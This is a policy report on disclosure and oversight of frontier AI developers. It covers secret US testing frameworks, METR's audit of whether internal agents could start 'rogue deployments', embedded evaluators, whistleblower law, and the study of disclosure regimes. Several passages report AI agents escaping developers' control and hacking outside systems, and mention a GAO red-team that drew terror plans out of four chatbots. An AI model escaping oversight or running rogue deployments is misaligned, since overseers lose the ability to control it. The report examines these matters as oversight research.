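*Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) describes a bill that would require large AI contractors to report acute national security risks within 72 hours. The Pentagon would then have seven days to tell the armed services committees, but the bill would not require anyone to tell the public. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) presents the bill as a way to extend oversight of commercial models already in use.

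### Tests of companies' models

The US government has become more secretive about its tests of frontier models as those tests have become more important. A small centre in the Commerce Department runs them. In 2026, officials renamed the centre from CAISI to CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

In May the centre announced in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that it would test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI* reports that the centre had already completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models* notes that the administration gave no details of the agreements or of any controls it might impose on a model that did badly.

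The following month, officials reportedly ordered the centre to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do, as relayed in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026). By November it had stopped publishing research and had no permanent leader, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Two former officials said the centre's staff had also been asked to report informally to a White House office. Scale AI, one of the centre's company partners, could still publish, and in October it released a 600-question chemistry test it had developed with the centre. In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, a Scale executive explains why evaluators need questions that no model has seen before. That is a good reason to keep test questions secret,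 but not to withhold the scores.

Other governments may have to wait for access too. In September the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to Britain's AI Security Institute until American officials had tested them, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

#### The fight over seven pages

The White House's framework for reviewing models before release has been even harder to see. Three people familiar with the discussions told Axios that only companies taking part would get the details (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act in August and sued in September. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen (2026) objects that the administration set up the reviews without legislation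 and has not disclosed their legal basis. The government calls the reviews voluntary, but outsiders can't tell how voluntary they are without seeing the terms.

The first 132 pages that officials handed over were almost entirely redacted, as Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, showed. Protect Democracy narrowed its request. On 30 October the government replied that it had found 30 records, 60 pages in all, and would release none of them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) lists what they were:

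- The framework itself, seven pages long and dated 31 July. Officials claimed exemptions for national security, for information that another statute protects, and for internal deliberations.
- A seven-page draft of an executive order, which the government identified as the record on the framework's legal authority. Officials claimed only the exemption that covers deliberations and legal advice.
- Twenty-eight messages, 46 pages in total, telling AI companies which "trusted partners" could use a model before its release. Officials cited national security, the other statute and confidential business information, because they had drawn up the list from companies' customer lists.

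There is a reasonable case for keeping some of this secret. If a model is good at hacking, a list of everyone with early access to it would show thieves whom to target. Secrecy about the legal authority is different, because officials did not claim that revealing it would endanger national security. According to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, a White House spokesperson defended the secrecy in September by saying that the administration need not "broadcast" even unclassified material. As of early November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's claims.

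### How a company's report becomes secret

These exemptions could also keep the public from seeing plans that a law required companies to report to federal officials. Suppose Larkfield, the imagined developer, sends the Commerce Department its plan to hand research over to AI agents. If a journalist asks for a copy, the department might be able to withhold it under several exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act.

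Exemption 4 protects confidential business information. Courts generally used to ask whether releasing the information would cause substantial competitive harm, but the Supreme Court dropped that test in 2019. Information is now confidential if its owner normally keeps it private, at least when the government has promised to keep it private too. Larkfield would have little trouble meeting this standard. A separate law makes it a crime for officials to leak trade secrets.

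If officials classify parts of the plan, Exemption 1 protects those parts too. Exemption 3 applies when another statute requires secrecy. For the testing framework, the government relied on a 2015 law about sharing cyber threat information. Exemption 5 can cover the officials' discussions, so the journalist might never learn whether anyone in government thought the plan was dangerous.

Officials are supposed to release whatever they can separate from the protected material, but they decided that nothing in the testing framework could be separated. Exemption 4 doesn't stop Larkfield itself from publishing the plan. Legislators who want the public to see such plans would therefore do better to make companies publish them, as Illinois does with audit summaries, than to rely on freedom of information law to get them from government files.

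### If the state built frontier AI itself

A government project to build AGI could be more secret than any of these activities. Such a project is hypothetical, although in 2024 a congressional advisory commission on China urged the United States to set up a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI. OMB's transparency rules would cover little of it, because they exempt AI in national security systems and most basic and applied research. Their definition of an agency also excludes government-owned laboratories run by contractors, including those that do defence research.

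A private developer has to deal with customers, competitors, journalists and courts. Its employees can resign and explain why, as Jacob Coxon did. In a classified project, the president's appointees could build the system, judge whether it was safe, and decide who was allowed to know. An engineer who went public could go to prison. Deana El-Mallawany, the lead lawyer in Protect Democracy's case, told Marcus that secret rules known only to a few powerful people are fertile ground for corruption, autocratic abuse and avoidable mistakes. She was describing a framework for reviewing other people's models, and the danger would be greater if the government owned a system that could help the people in power stay in power.

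Defenders of secrecy reply that adversaries read whatever a government publishes. An adversary might use a timetable to work out when the model would be worth stealing, or a list of failed tests to work out how to attack it. This is a strong argument for keeping security arrangements, known weaknesses and exact dates secret, but a much weaker one for withholding the project's legal authority, its total cost and the division of responsibility among officials. It is harder to decide whether to publish the conditions for stopping the project, since a rival that knew them could try to trigger a halt, perhaps by sabotaging a test.

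In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) proposes internal checks meant to make up for lost outside scrutiny. Technical teams would report at regular intervals, whenever they scaled up training by a set amount, and whenever a model showed any of a list of dangerous abilities. Urgent warnings would go through a channel like the one US intelligence agencies have used since 1959, which in its first year cut the time for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Staff who disagreed with a safety decision could have someone else argue their case without naming them. Congress would give a board of technical experts the power to approve or block new training runs.

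This would be a good defence against honest leaders overlooking a danger, but a weaker one against leaders trying to hide it, because the warnings would go to the board, officials in the executive branch, and the project's own auditors and risk team. Its effectiveness would depend largely on who could dismiss board members and whether those members could take a complaint to Congress.

### Showing plans to a few people, or showing them later

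Briefings for legislators with security clearance are the easiest compromise to arrange. These legislators can withhold funding or change the law, but they usually can't discuss what they hear with outside experts, so they may not know which questions to ask. Inspectors general, who investigate agencies from within and also report to Congress, have more time and can demand documents. However, the president can remove them, and Trump dismissed about 17 in January 2025.

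The GAO is better protected because it works for Congress. It has also shown that an official body can publish alarming test results without helping anyone to misuse them. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* reports that GAO staff secretly tested the four models in the spring of 2026 by asking for help with terrorist attacks. All four resisted somewhat, but the testers got a plan from each in under 12 hours, and outside experts confirmed that the plans were viable. The GAO published these findings in November but left out its prompts, the recipes, and which model had produced which plan. Readers therefore know that all four companies' safeguards failed, but can't compare them.

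A government can also publish its plans after a delay. The best-known example is the Smyth Report, the official history of the atomic bomb project. During the war, officials told a few leaders in Congress about the bomb because they needed help getting the money approved. Most members voted for the money without knowing what it was for. Harry Truman got his first full briefing in April 1945, after becoming president.

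The War Department released the Smyth Report on 12 August 1945, six days after the bombing of Hiroshima. Henry DeWolf Smyth, the Princeton physicist who wrote it, explained that citizens are ultimately responsible for national policy and need information to make it wisely. He described the physics, the organisation and the methods of producing uranium and plutonium for bombs, but not how to design a bomb. The editors considered an important fact safe to publish if, for example, competent scientists already knew it or could work it out, or if a small team in a good college laboratory could discover it within a year. An AI project could use a similar test, though AI agents would make it much harder to judge what a small team could discover in a year.

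The Soviets did read it, and their publishers soon printed a Russian translation. But Soviet spies had already obtained far more sensitive material, including details of the bomb's design, despite wartime secrecy that kept most of Congress uninformed.

The Smyth Report came too late to affect the decision to use the bomb. In June 1945 project scientists in Chicago, led by James Franck, had urged the government to demonstrate the bomb publicly before using it against Japan. Their memorandum was secret, so nobody outside the government could support or challenge their argument until after Hiroshima. The Smyth Report was more useful in 1946, when it gave legislators and journalists an official account to work from as Congress passed a law moving atomic energy from the army to a civilian commission. The same law made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it,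 and three years later a small group of officials and cleared scientists debated in secret whether to build the hydrogen bomb.

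## How can outsiders check whether a disclosure is true?

A company that makes a disclosure usually decides what to measure, which results to report and what to black out. Suppose Larkfield, the imagined developer, announces that its monitors check 98 percent of what its research agents do. The figure might be false. It might be true, but the unmonitored 2 percent might include everything done by the agents that edit the training code. Or it might be true only of the quiet week that Larkfield chose to measure.

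An outsider who has only the announcement can't tell these cases apart. They would have to inspect the company or hear from an employee. The threat of a penalty may also make the company more careful about what it says.

### Four companies and one questionnaire

The broadest outside check so far is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR is a nonprofit that tests frontier models, and Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part. METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without any person's knowledge or permission. The work had five steps:

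1. METR worked out what it would need to know to judge the risk, and wrote a questionnaire.
2. Each company answered it, describing what its models could do, how it used and monitored them, and how fast its research was moving. Each also gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the raw text in which they reason before answering.
3. METR tested the models and wrote a private report for each company.
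4. Each company decided which of its non-public facts METR could publish.
5. METR wrote one public report, sent the companies a draft a week ahead, and published it in May. The companies had no right to approve it.

METR concluded that in February and March 2026 the companies' internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but couldn't have made them very hard to shut down. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the access let METR put a limit on the risk without the caveats that earlier projects needed.

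METR acknowledged weaknesses in the arrangement. Any company could have left silently before it approved the release of its information, so a fifth company could have left because it disliked what METR was finding, without readers ever knowing. Companies could also remove non-public facts, and METR mentioned a removal only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions.

METR also needs companies to keep cooperating. It was therefore slow to contest redactions, avoided inviting comparisons between the companies, and sometimes dropped an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to the risk. METR still stands by its conclusions. But because the report avoids comparing the four companies, it gives little help to readers who want to know which of them describes its own safety honestly.

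Ajeya Cotra, who helped run the process at METR, described a different problem in *Total research transparency would be nice* (2026). She wrote that every question had to have an obvious connection to the risk that AI systems would act against people's intentions. For example, METR could ask whether a model reasoned in something other than readable language, and all four companies said theirs did not. It could not ask a company to describe its training process in detail and then follow up on anything that sounded odd. METR could therefore use the questionnaire to check worries it already had, but was unlikely to discover new ones.

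The answers also passed through lawyers and communications staff before METR got them. For months, only a small group at METR could discuss the material. Once redaction was finished and they could talk to other specialists, new considerations came up immediately. Cotra would prefer nearly all frontier research to be open, but expects a more limited system of outside audits.

### A closer look at one company

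METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026, but no second report on the four companies seems to have appeared by early December. In November, METR published a much deeper study of how much AI was speeding up research at one company, Anthropic. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR estimated capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration.

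Anthropic gave METR training figures, results from unreleased models, forecasts and interviews. It let METR publish its overall conclusions about risk but blacked out much of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German version of the report, includes METR's warning that the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than is ideal. METR did publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

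The redactions matter because the study bears on whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a doubling of the pace of AI progress through automation. Cotra thought, from her reading of the study, that it had. Other readers can't tell whether she is right, because the estimated range extends from well below a doubling to well above it, and METR attributes most, but not all, of the acceleration to AI. The redacted evidence might reduce this uncertainty, but researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to fit it together.

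### Evaluators with a desk in the building

Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that embedded evaluators are the first step in the plan for slowing AI development that Dario Amodei published on 12 September 2026. With access like an employee's, they could watch a model's training, talk to staff and investigate any suspicion, which METR could not do with a questionnaire.

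The first evaluator Anthropic named was the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, would lead the work. The two companies already had a joint business group, and Anthropic would pay for the evaluation. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* compares this arrangement with an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess. Anthropic also wants evaluators to be financially independent of it. Accenture is large enough that it may not depend on the income, but it could still lose the partnership.

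The arrangement with METR looks better. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company computers, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings about risks, incidents or its practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR can publicly object to them without revealing what they cover.

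METR is the only evaluator with this much freedom. Anthropic has two lower tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier need the company's permission to publish. That tier includes SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Days before the announcement, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what reviewers could publish.

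Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. A bank doesn't choose its examiners and can't end their access when the arrangement becomes uncomfortable. Examiners' reports on individual banks are normally confidential, while METR can publish its findings. Publication can embarrass Anthropic, but METR can't force it to make changes.

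#### What OpenAI offered

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November, and their terms give a good deal less than the employee-like access that Altman had promised in September. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, goes through them:

- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, looking at whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether safeguards would notice. If an employee tells Apollo something, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so.
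- METR is examining misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning. METR had proposed a broader survey. The two have agreed in principle to a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, but not on its scope.
- Transluce has six weeks to judge the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A longer assessment may follow in early 2027.
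- Goodfire studies models' inner workings during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers, although it will publish some findings.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone not on an approved list. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for this kind of work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

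These four assessments are useful research, and no law required OpenAI to allow them. But as Mowshowitz points out, none of them covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which is the main omission for checking disclosures.

Both companies depend on METR, which also investigated the Hugging Face attack. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, says it has struggled to hire enough researchers despite having the money, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. If METR made a mistake or lost its access, few organisations could take its place.

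### The White House accord

OpenAI presented its assessments as support for the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed on 29 September with leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. As Mascellino describes it, the accord has four layers. Companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and use. An internal team should check that these controls work. An independent outside auditor or evaluator should assess them, and an independent committee of the board should receive everyone's reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

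The auditor's findings therefore go to the board. The accord doesn't require anyone to publish them or send them to a regulator, whereas Illinois will make companies publish a redacted audit report. A company could fix serious faults that an audit found and never mention the faults or the audit. It could also choose an auditor that was unlikely to find much.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duties. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that his adviser David Sacks presented it as the industry accepting responsibility for safety, while Amodei signed it but called it only "a start". The board committee may turn out to be the most useful part of the accord because directors, unlike an outside evaluator, can dismiss executives, though they need enough independence to do so.

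### Employees who speak up

Employees often know about a problem long before an auditor does. Basu notes that on the day of the accord, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An employee who passes such a warning to outsiders risks being fired and possibly sued, so outsiders can rely on employees to come forward only if the law protects those who do.

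| | Who has protection | What they can report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California (SB 53) | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | The attorney general, federal authorities, or people in the company with authority over the employee or the problem |
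| European Union | Employees, former employees, contractors, job applicants and others who learn of a breach through work | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act | The company or a public authority; the public in some cases, such as imminent danger |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed US law) | Employees and contractors | Breaches of federal law, or failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger from AI | Federal regulators, Congress or the company |

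California's list of protected people is the shortest. The bill as introduced would also have covered contractors and unpaid advisers. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises the late amendments that narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards. An engineer who trains models might see more of a company's plans than anyone on the safety team and still not be covered. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, did that kind of work. Another California law protects employees generally when they report suspected lawbreaking, but a dangerous plan may be legal.

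SB 53 requires large developers to let covered employees report dangers anonymously within the company, and to update them every month on what the company is doing about the report. From 2027, the attorney general will publish a yearly summary of employees' reports to the state.

A dispute at OpenAI shows another gap in outside checking. In early October the company dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), they allege that OpenAI used pretexts to punish them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing any of its intellectual property. OpenAI says that the three broke clear rules on handling sensitive information and that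 it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*.

Outsiders can't tell who is right, since neither side has published the evidence. But SB 53 doesn't include evaluators in its list of recipients, so a California employee who confides in one has no protection under that law, even if the company invited the evaluator in. The three researchers said their dismissal was already having a chilling effect on former colleagues. That would be a serious problem for embedded evaluation, which depends on employees being willing to talk. A simple remedy would be to add evaluators to the list, at least for conversations about risk.

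The European rules are broader, but they would do little for an engineer in San Francisco, and they protect only reports of lawbreaking. The proposed federal law would protect reports of some dangers even when no law is broken.

### Penalties for false statements

California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, or about whether it follows its own safety framework. The law excuses a statement made in good faith that was reasonable in the circumstances. Without this exception, a company could be fined for any honest risk estimate that turned out too low, and companies would stop giving estimates.

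Older laws against deceiving the public also apply. On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under the state's Unfair Competition Law and for public nuisance. He alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models under strict controls and constant oversight, while ignoring or missing signs that agents were escaping, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports OpenAI's response that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has found, and that it has been open about the incident, publishing technical and independent reports. No court has ruled on the claims.

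IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the state wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. The complaint mentions more than 80 occasions on which OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents during testing. If a court counted 80 violations, one for each occasion, the two named OpenAI entities would together owe $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500), a trivial sum for them. The total could be enormous if the court instead counted every misleading message that reached a customer. California courts have counted in roughly that way before. In 2022, an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The state is also asking for OpenAI's profits from the alleged misconduct and an order requiring it to change its practices.

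ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces national consumer-protection law, opened an investigation at the end of September into possible unfair or deceptive acts by AI companies. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that the agency has since subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for marketing materials and documents on security incidents and safeguards. A subpoena gives investigators a power that METR lacks, because a company can't silently withdraw or send only the answers its lawyers approve.

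The FTC has long treated a company's breach of its own privacy policy as deception. It could try the same argument against a company that advertised independent audits under the White House accord and then never had them done. But a statement counts as deceptive only if it is likely to affect what consumers do, and a plan for automating research may not affect which chatbot people choose.

Lying about plans is harder to punish than lying about facts, because a company can honestly change its mind. A prosecutor would have to prove that the company never meant to carry out the plan, probably using emails or testimony.

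### Which check would catch Larkfield?

Larkfield could mislead the public in several ways, and some checks are more likely than others to expose each one. The entries below are rough judgements, because most of these arrangements are too new to have a track record.

| What Larkfield does | Outside assessment by questionnaire | Embedded evaluator | Employee | Legal investigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
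| Exaggerates how well its monitors work | Good chance, if the evaluator can test them | Good chance | Good chance, if someone on the monitoring team objects | Usually only after an accident |
| Leaves out a danger that nobody asked about | Poor chance | Fair chance, if the evaluator chooses the questions | Good chance, if someone will take the risk | Poor chance before an accident |
| Redacts evidence to hide bad news | Poor chance, if Larkfield controls the redactions | Fair chance, if the evaluator can object publicly | Fair chance | Good chance, with a subpoena |
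| Publishes a plan that its board has already abandoned | Poor chance | Poor chance without access to executives' messages and meetings | Fair chance, but few people would know | Fair chance, through emails and testimony |

The last row matters most to anyone who wants companies to publish their plans, and the checks that exist in December 2026 are weakest there. Evaluators have mostly studied models, while the evidence about a plan is in budgets, board minutes and messages between executives. An evaluator who could compare Larkfield's published plan with its internal computing budget every quarter would notice fairly soon if the company had promised caution but reserved most of its chips for automated research. METR's staff at Anthropic may have enough access to try something like this. OpenAI's four assessors almost certainly do not, because they have no access to Slack and can talk only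 to people on an approved list.

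## Does compulsory disclosure change behaviour?

A company can publish an accurate plan, let outsiders check it, and still do what it would have done in secret. California's SB 53 has applied for less than a year, too short to show whether disclosure laws change what AI developers do. But governments have required other organisations to disclose information for decades, and researchers have studied the effects on drug trials, factory emissions and restaurant kitchens. They have also run laboratory experiments on how disclosure affects advice.

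### How disclosure is supposed to work

Fung, Graham and Weil (2007), in *Full Disclosure*, analysed 18 policies, including company accounts, nutrition labels and school report cards. They call these policies "targeted transparency": a government makes organisations publish particular facts, in the hope that people will use them and the organisations will behave better. The process, which they call an action cycle, has four steps:

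1. People who could use the information receive and understand it.
2. They change a decision because of it, such as where to eat or which shares to buy.
3. The organisation notices the change and works out the reason.
4. It fixes the underlying problem.

The cycle can fail at any step. Suppose the law made Larkfield, the imagined developer, publish its plan to hand its research over to AI agents. The plan might appear on page 90, where nobody reads it, or customers might read it but keep buying because Larkfield's model writes the best code. If some customers do leave, Larkfield may think its prices drove them away. Or it may understand why they left but start calling the agents "research tools" so that it no longer has to mention them. The Transparency Policy Project, which Fung, Graham and Weil run, lists similar causes of failure: people can absorb only so much information, companies game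 the rules, and users often have no real choice.

Fung and colleagues think better design can prevent many of these failures, but the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider disagree. In *More Than You Wanted to Know*, Ben-Shahar (2014) writes that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good". In *The Failure of Mandated Discourse*, Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2011) blame the politics behind these laws, the incentives of the organisations that must comply, and readers' limited ability to use the information. They argue that a disclosure rule costs a legislature almost nothing, so legislatures keep adding more, until nobody could read everything that companies send them. The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure* replies that Ben-Shahar and Schneider ignore many cases in which disclosure seems to work.

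Their best examples involve ordinary people facing unfamiliar decisions, such as a borrower with a stack of mortgage papers. The readers of an AI plan would mostly be regulators, journalists and researchers, who read such documents for a living. They are likely to understand the plan, so if it fails to change behaviour, the more likely reason is that they have no way to act on it.

The political part of the criticism of mandated disclosure applies fully to AI. In *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure*, Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2015) argue that policymakers should decide which problems need serious regulation and then work out what would help. California tried disclosure first, and by November 2026 its governor was releasing recommendations for stricter rules.

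### Clinical trials: publishing the plan first

Clinical trial registration is the closest existing model for disclosing AI plans, because researchers have to state what they intend to measure before they report their results.

Without trial registration, a researcher can test a useless drug and still report a success. Suppose a trial measures ten unrelated outcomes, each with a 5 percent chance of looking significant by luck. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 percent. The researcher can then write the paper as if the trial had been designed to test that outcome. A public register prevents this by recording the main outcome in advance.

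*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57 percent) found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8 percent) published from 2000 onwards. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

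In 12 of the 25 later trials, at least one outcome that researchers had not declared as the main one showed a significant cardiovascular benefit. If researchers had still been free to choose their main outcome after seeing the results, they could have reported success in almost half of the trials, not far below the old rate.

Kaplan and Irvin say they can't prove registration caused the change. Ordinary heart care was also improving, which makes it harder for a new treatment to show a benefit, and the institute had become more involved in designing trials. In their list, 18 of the 25 later trials were first funded before 2000, the year the public register opened, so many of these researchers must have registered their plans with the work already under way. The 8 percent figure may also be unusually low. In *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials*, a review of 120 very large trials,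 33 (28 percent) favoured the treatment on the main outcome.

Even if registration was the main cause, it worked by stopping researchers from changing their measure of success after seeing the results, not by improving the drugs. A register of AI plans might similarly stop a company from setting a vague goal and later announcing success on whichever measure turned out well.

Researchers have also broken the rules on a large scale. A 2007 law requires many American trials to post their results within a year of finishing. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre reported in The Lancet in 2020 that, of 4,209 trials whose results were due, 41 percent had posted them on time and 36 percent had not posted them at all. The law allowed fines of more than $10,000 a day, but the government had never imposed one by then.

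Some researchers registered a plan and then departed from it without telling readers. In a project called COMPare, Goldacre and others checked 67 trials in five leading medical journals against the outcomes the researchers had specified beforehand. They found 58 with discrepancies serious enough to justify a letter to the journal, and the journals published 23. The discrepancies got through even though these journals were among the most carefully edited in science and the plans were often easy to find online. A register of AI plans would need somebody whose job is to compare each plan with what happened.

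### Factories: the Toxics Release Inventory

In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Two years later the US Congress passed a law requiring factories to report how much of some 300 toxic chemicals they released each year. The Environmental Protection Agency publishes the figures, plant by plant, as the Toxics Release Inventory. The law set no limits on emissions, but between 1988 and 1999 reported releases of the chemicals on the original list fell by almost half.

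There is good evidence that companies and investors paid attention. Just before the first reporting deadline, the chemical company Monsanto pledged to cut its toxic air emissions by 90 percent by the end of 1992. *Pollution as News* (Hamilton, 1995) found that companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in market value on the day the first figures came out. *Information as Regulation* (Konar and Cohen, 1997) found that the companies whose shares fell most later cut their emissions more than others in their industries.

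It is much less clear how much of the overall fall the inventory caused. The law applied to the whole country at once, so there was no comparison group. Congress also tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990, which could explain part of the fall. Some of the reported fall may not have been real, because factories could estimate their emissions instead of measuring them. De Marchi and Hamilton (2006) compared the reports with readings from air monitors and found that the measured drops were not always as large as the reported ones.

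For many uses of a chemical, a factory has to report only if it uses more than 10,000 pounds a year. If it cuts its use from 10,100 pounds to 9,900, its reported emissions can drop to zero although little has changed. Lori Bennear (2008) estimated that this effect could account for up to 40 percent of the decline in reported emissions in Massachusetts. AI laws have thresholds too, and a developer could plan a training run to stop just short of 10^26 operations.

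### Restaurants: a famous success under review

For years, the best evidence for compulsory disclosure came from restaurants in Los Angeles County. In November 1997 a local television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of unsanitary kitchens. Two months later the county began issuing hygiene grade cards for restaurants to display in their windows. Inspectors had long scored restaurants, but restaurants had not displayed the scores.

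In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), Jin and Leslie followed 13,544 restaurants from 1996 to 1998. The grade cards raised inspection scores by about 5 percent. A restaurant's revenue had not responded to its score before the cards, but afterwards restaurants with an A earned 5 percent more than those with a B. Hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20 percent. Every step of the action cycle seemed to have worked. *Full Disclosure* presented the cards as a model, and nearly 30 jurisdictions worldwide later adopted restaurant grades.

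Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, had believed the hospital result and wanted to use it to design their own experiment. When they extended the hospital data from 5 years to 26, they found that one of California's largest recorded salmonella outbreaks had hit the south of the state in the mid-1990s, mainly because of contamination at a single egg ranch. Infections were already falling when Los Angeles introduced the cards. In 1998 reported salmonella cases fell by 20 percent in Los Angeles and by 41 percent in neighbouring Orange County, which did not grade its restaurants. Ho and colleagues found the same apparent effect when they reran the original analysis as if the rest of Southern California had introduced the cards instead of Los Angeles.

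Jin and Leslie (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading: Reply*, conceded that the decline in foodborne illness in Los Angeles was not significantly different from the decline in the rest of Southern California. They suggested that the benefits of the grade cards might have spread to nearby counties. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, thought this unlikely because the region covers more than 55,000 square miles and the supposed effect appeared throughout it in the first quarter of 1998, before inspectors could have graded most restaurants even in Los Angeles.

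A randomised trial has since supported the sceptics. Handan-Nader, Ho and Elias (2020) worked with King County, which includes Seattle, to introduce a restaurant rating system in random order. Their paper, *Feasible Policy Evaluation by Design*, reports no appreciable effect on foodborne illness.

Nobody in this dispute has overturned the findings on revenue and inspection scores. But Jin and Leslie relied on the hospital figures to show that kitchens were cleaner and that inspectors hadn't just become more generous. Without those figures, the question is open again. The Transparency Policy Project acknowledges some evidence that inspectors grew more lenient, and Ho found grade inflation in San Diego.

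Diners respond to hygiene grades when they see them while choosing a restaurant. According to *Digitizing Disclosure*, posting hygiene scores on the review site Yelp in San Francisco reduced people's intention to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12 percent compared with other restaurants. A warning on the worst restaurants' pages reduced it by a further 9 percent, and restaurants that received a warning became less likely to receive another.

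Researchers took more than 15 years to discover that the best-known health benefit of disclosure was probably a coincidence of timing, even though hospitals record food poisoning every day. Catastrophes caused by AI are too rare to count in this way. If an AI company's safety scores rose after a disclosure law, it would be even harder to tell whether safety had improved or only the scores had.

### When disclosure makes advice worse

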